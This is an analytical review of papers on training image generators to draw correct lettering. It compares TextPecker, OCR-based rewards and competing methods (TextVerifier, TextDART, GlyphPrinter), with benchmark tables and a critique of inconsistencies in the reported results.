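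| Images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Flaw detection (F1), untrained InternVL3-8B | Flaw detection (F1), TextPecker | Well-formed text returned, untrained | Well-formed text returned, TextPecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.000 | 0.752 | 66.6% | 83.3% |
| Low contrast | 0.364 | 0.800 | 74.2% | 83.9% |
| Extremely stylised fonts | 0.087 | 0.571 | 58.8% | 57.7% |

The reader is weakest on heavily stylised fonts, where training improved the detection of flaws but not transcription. The team explains that artists deliberately join strokes, add symbols or turn letters into pictures, so there is no fixed standard for a correct letter. Training on decorative lettering could therefore favour plain fonts, as it could with an OCR engine.

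### Results for three generators

Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5), FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image with Flow-GRPO. In one run, the reward was the edit similarity of PP-OCRv5's reading, and in the other it came from TextPecker. The table gives results on GenTextEval, a set of 314 English and 417 Chinese prompts with four images for each. TextPecker supplied all the scores, with a factor of 1 instead of 5 in the structural score.

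| Generator and language | Structural, untrained | Structural, OCR reward | Structural, TextPecker | Wording, untrained | Wording, OCR reward | Wording, TextPecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5, English | 0.671 | 0.940 | 0.959 | 0.265 | 0.462 | 0.506 |
| FLUX, English | 0.672 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.336 | 0.602 | 0.719 |
| Qwen-Image, English | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.729 | 0.827 | 0.837 |
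| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.897 |

TextPecker's reward gave the best result in every row. On the two other Chinese benchmarks, Qwen-Image's wording score rose with it from 0.732 to 0.875 on OneIG-Bench and from 0.834 to 0.908 on LongText-Bench. With the OCR reward, the scores reached 0.856 and 0.886. TextPecker adds little to training time. For SD3.5, 100 training steps took 5.52 hours with it and 5.40 hours with PP-OCRv5.

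The largest gain over the OCR reward is in FLUX's wording score, and an ablation shows where it comes from.

| Reward used to train FLUX | Structural score | Wording score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.336 |
| PP-OCRv5, edit similarity of the whole text | 0.976 | 0.602 |
| PP-OCRv5, word-by-word matching | 0.976 | 0.644 |
| TextPecker's reader, word-by-word matching | 0.984 | 0.702 |
| The same, with the structural score added | 0.988 | 0.719 |

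Better matching accounts for 0.042 of the total gain of 0.117, the new reader for 0.058 and the structural score for 0.017. A developer could therefore get more than a third of the improvement by keeping an ordinary OCR engine and changing only the comparison code. Some of that share may be an artefact, because the benchmark's wording score uses the same matching formula as the reward.

In the SD3.5 ablation, the new reader produced most of the structural gain, raising that score from 0.910 to 0.956. But the generator trained with the plain OCR reward scores 0.907 in the ablation and 0.940 in the main results. The paper says that a different version of TextPecker scored the ablation, yet the untrained generator and the one trained with the full reward each have the same score in both places, to three decimals. Two different readers are unlikely to agree so exactly. If the OCR result instead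 comes from a second training run, results vary between runs by more than the 0.019 difference between the two rewards in the main table.

### Do OCR rewards mislead training?

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the OCR-based reward improved every generator's structural score on every benchmark. On GenTextEval in English, it produced 93% of TextPecker's structural gain for SD3.5, 96% for FLUX and 89% for Qwen-Image. Zhu and colleagues blame misleading OCR-based rewards for the malformed text that even the best generators still draw, but these results support a weaker claim.

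An OCR reward can do this without marking flaws, because a misread or skipped letter raises the edit distance. The reward also penalises unrequested text, and the team observed that training with it reduced such text. Much of that text was probably illegible, so removing it would raise the structural score even if the remaining letters were no better drawn.

After training with the OCR reward, about 2.4% of the characters FLUX drew were malformed, compared with 1.2% after training with TextPecker. A gap like this is expected if the OCR engine reads slightly flawed letters as correct. The gap looks tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, but it matters for a printed poster, where 50 characters would include about 1.2 malformed ones on average instead of 0.6.

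The OCR reward fell further short of TextPecker in Chinese, where it achieved only half of TextPecker's structural gain on GenTextEval, 71% on LongText-Bench and 82% on OneIG-Bench. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a plausible reason in *TextVerifier*. An OCR engine usually reads a malformed Chinese character as the intended one, whereas a wrongly drawn English letter usually changes the word it reads. In their example, PP-OCRv6 assigns a confidence above 0.99 to a character that is clearly wrong.

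All the structural and wording scores come from the same version of TextPecker that supplied the reward, so a generator could raise its scores by drawing letters that this reader rates highly. The benchmarks' original scores are a partial check because they use other readers, either an OCR engine or Qwen2.5-VL. On these scores, the generators trained with TextPecker beat those trained with the OCR reward in 9 of 11 comparisons and lost the other two by 0.004 or less. This is good evidence that some of the gain is real, since the OCR-trained generators should have an advantage on OCR-based scores.

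The size of the gain is less certain. The supplement repeats the experiment with newer training techniques and adds rewards for human preference and aesthetics, because training on lettering alone makes the images look worse. In this setting, FLUX's lead over the OCR reward in wording shrank from 0.117 to 0.023, while Qwen-Image's lead in English grew from 0.010 to 0.068. The version of TextPecker based on InternVL3 supplied both the reward and the scores, so this is not an independent check either.

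### When two scores disagree

On CVTG-2K, the benchmark with several texts in each picture, the scores for SD3.5 conflict. The OCR-based score, an average of word accuracy, is 0.513 after training with the OCR reward and 0.596 after training with TextPecker. TextPecker's wording score is 0.671 after training with the OCR reward but only 0.593 after training with TextPecker.

Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that OCR-based scores overestimate performance on structurally flawed text. That would explain the result only if the generator trained with TextPecker drew more flawed text for the OCR engine to misread as correct. But the structural scores of the two generators are almost the same, 0.943 and 0.944, so even if the engine read every flawed letter as the requested one, it should have raised both generators' scores about equally. The explanation would also be an odd defence of the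 method, since it would mean that the OCR reward had produced the better wording.

The two scores may penalise different mistakes. Judging by its name, word accuracy probably counts only the requested words that the engine reads exactly, whereas the wording score gives partial credit for near-misses and deducts for surplus text. Suppose a prompt asks for four words of four letters. One image has two correct words and two with a single wrong letter. Its word accuracy is 0.5 and its wording score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.875. Another image has three correct words, one with a wrong letter and one unrequested word. Its word accuracy is 0.75, but its wording score is 1 − (0.25 + 1) / 5 = 0.75. Training with TextPecker could have made SD3.5 draw more words correctly and also more unrequested words, although its reward penalises unrequested words.

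The paper does not report surplus words separately, so this remains a guess. The loss did recur in the supplement's second set of experiments, where SD3.5's wording score on CVTG-2K was lower with TextPecker, at 0.587 compared with 0.621, although its structural score was higher. On LongText-Bench, FLUX's original benchmark score was also higher with TextPecker than with the OCR reward, by 7.5 points, but its wording score was 3.5 points lower.

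### Tests by other groups

Chen and colleagues tested TextPecker on 7,358 Chinese characters from 308 generated images. Annotators had confirmed 642 of the characters as wrong. TextPecker found 76.5% of these, but only 48.0% of the characters it marked were wrong, for an F1 of 0.590.

These figures imply that TextPecker found about 491 of the faulty characters and wrongly marked about 532 of the 6,716 correct ones, or 8%. If false alarms occurred independently, a correct title of eleven characters would have a 60% chance of at least one. With the factor of 5, one false alarm in eleven characters lowers the structural score from 1 to 0.545. Random false alarms would mostly slow training. If they cluster in certain fonts, as the results on stylised lettering suggest, they would steer the generator away from those fonts.

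Part of the gap between 0.590 and the roughly 0.925 that Zhu and colleagues report for Chinese comes from differences between the tests. Only 9% of the characters in the new test were wrong, and precision falls when errors are rare. With the same error rates and equal numbers of correct and wrong characters, TextPecker's precision would be about 0.91 and its F1 about 0.83. Chen and colleagues also count a character as wrong if it has a single extra or missing stroke but anyone can still read it, while TextPecker's instructions exclude such cases. But developers now need to judge generators that make few mistakes, all of them slight.

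Other readers did worse than TextPecker on this test. Using PP-OCR's confidence to find wrong characters gave an F1 of 0.526, not far below TextPecker's. The best general-purpose VLM, Gemini 3.7 Flash, found 54% of the wrong characters. The published F1 for a general VLM is 0.329. If that score is for Gemini 3.7 Flash, about three quarters of the characters it marked as wrong were correct.

Chen and colleagues' own model, TextVerifier, reached 0.844. An OCR engine first identifies each character, and TextVerifier then measures how far the drawn character lies from a set of correct examples of it, without transcribing anything itself. To train the model on realistic mistakes, the researchers had an early and a late training version of another generator repaint the same character in the same place. The late version is usually better, so no one has to label the pairs. TextVerifier uses the expected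 character, but it has no language model that could copy the expected word into a transcription. It has only 0.36 billion parameters and takes 7.6 milliseconds per character. The same team built the model and the benchmark, and its lead over TextPecker has also not been tested independently.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, criticise TextPecker for giving the whole image a single score. If one image has a clean COFFEE and a malformed HOUSE, and another has the reverse, both get nearly the same reward, so the image generator learns almost nothing from the pair. Their reader, TextDART, is also a retrained Qwen3-VL-8B, but it outputs the position of each piece of text along with a transcription that marks malformed characters. Training then compares COFFEE only with COFFEE across the images, and applies the result to the part of the image where the word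 appears. They report better text accuracy and letter shapes than Flow-GRPO with either PP-OCRv5 or TextPecker as the reward. They also show images in which TextPecker misses flaws or marks the wrong characters, but a few examples chosen by a competing team are weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Learning from people's corrections

In *GlyphPrinter*, Shuai, Li and colleagues (2026) reject automatic readers as a source of rewards and have people mark the errors instead. They show examples where OCR engines and VLMs return identical text for correct and incorrect versions of the same lettering.

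The generator is a version of FLUX.1-dev that takes as input a picture of the requested text in a standard font and the position where each piece of text belongs. After an initial round of ordinary training, the team used it to generate ten images for each of almost 900 prompts and discarded the unattractive ones. Annotators compared the lettering in the remaining 7,117 images with the standard font and marked the correct and incorrect regions, then reviewed each other's work.

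Shuai and colleagues then used a form of Direct Preference Optimization that compares regions instead of whole images. Their example is a request for 12345, where one image has the first three digits right and another has the last two. Ordinary preference training would treat the first image as the winner and reward its wrong 45. The new method takes each region that is right in one image and wrong in another, and trains the model on

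L = (error on the correct region − original error) − (error on the wrong region − original error)

"Error" is how badly the model predicts the denoising step for that region, and "original error" is that error before preference training. Lowering L makes the correct version more likely and the wrong one less likely. The method also compares correct and incorrect regions within one image, but gives this comparison less weight.

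When the model draws a new image, the team can strengthen the effect by combining the models from before and after preference training:

prediction = (1 − w) × model before + w × model after

A weight w above 1 pushes the result further in the direction the training took. The formula applies only where text belongs, so the background does not change.

The table compares this generator with others. The first column of results gives the share of texts that Qwen2.5-VL read as fully correct on 97 prompts with complex Chinese characters. The other two columns give average ratings from 1 to 10 by 20 volunteers, who saw images for these prompts and 370 more in seven languages.

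| Generator | Complex Chinese texts read as correct | Accuracy of letter shapes, rated by people | Appearance, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlyphPrinter | 83.5% | 8.31 | 7.91 |
| GlyphPrinter before preference training | 69.8% | 7.53 | 7.95 |
| Qwen-Image | 36.8% | 7.97 | 8.07 |
| EasyText | 66.0% | 7.44 | 7.10 |
| X-Omni | 7.6% | 5.90 | 6.67 |

The comparison with the model's earlier stage is the most informative, because Qwen-Image and X-Omni don't receive a picture of the text they have to draw. Compared with that stage, people's rating of the letter shapes rose by 0.78 points, while their rating of appearance hardly changed. Most of the gain in the first column comes from preference training, which raised the share to 80.2% without the adjustment at drawing time. The human ratings matter most here, since Qwen2.5-VL is the kind of reader that the paper criticises. It ranked EasyText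 far ahead of Qwen-Image on complex characters, whereas the volunteers, who judged both sets of prompts, preferred Qwen-Image's letter shapes.

Shuai and colleagues did not train the same generator with an OCR reward or with TextPecker, so their results show that human corrections work but not that they work better than either alternative. The results also come from the team that built the model. Human labels describe the mistakes of the generator that drew the images, so people would have to mark new mistakes once training has removed the old ones.
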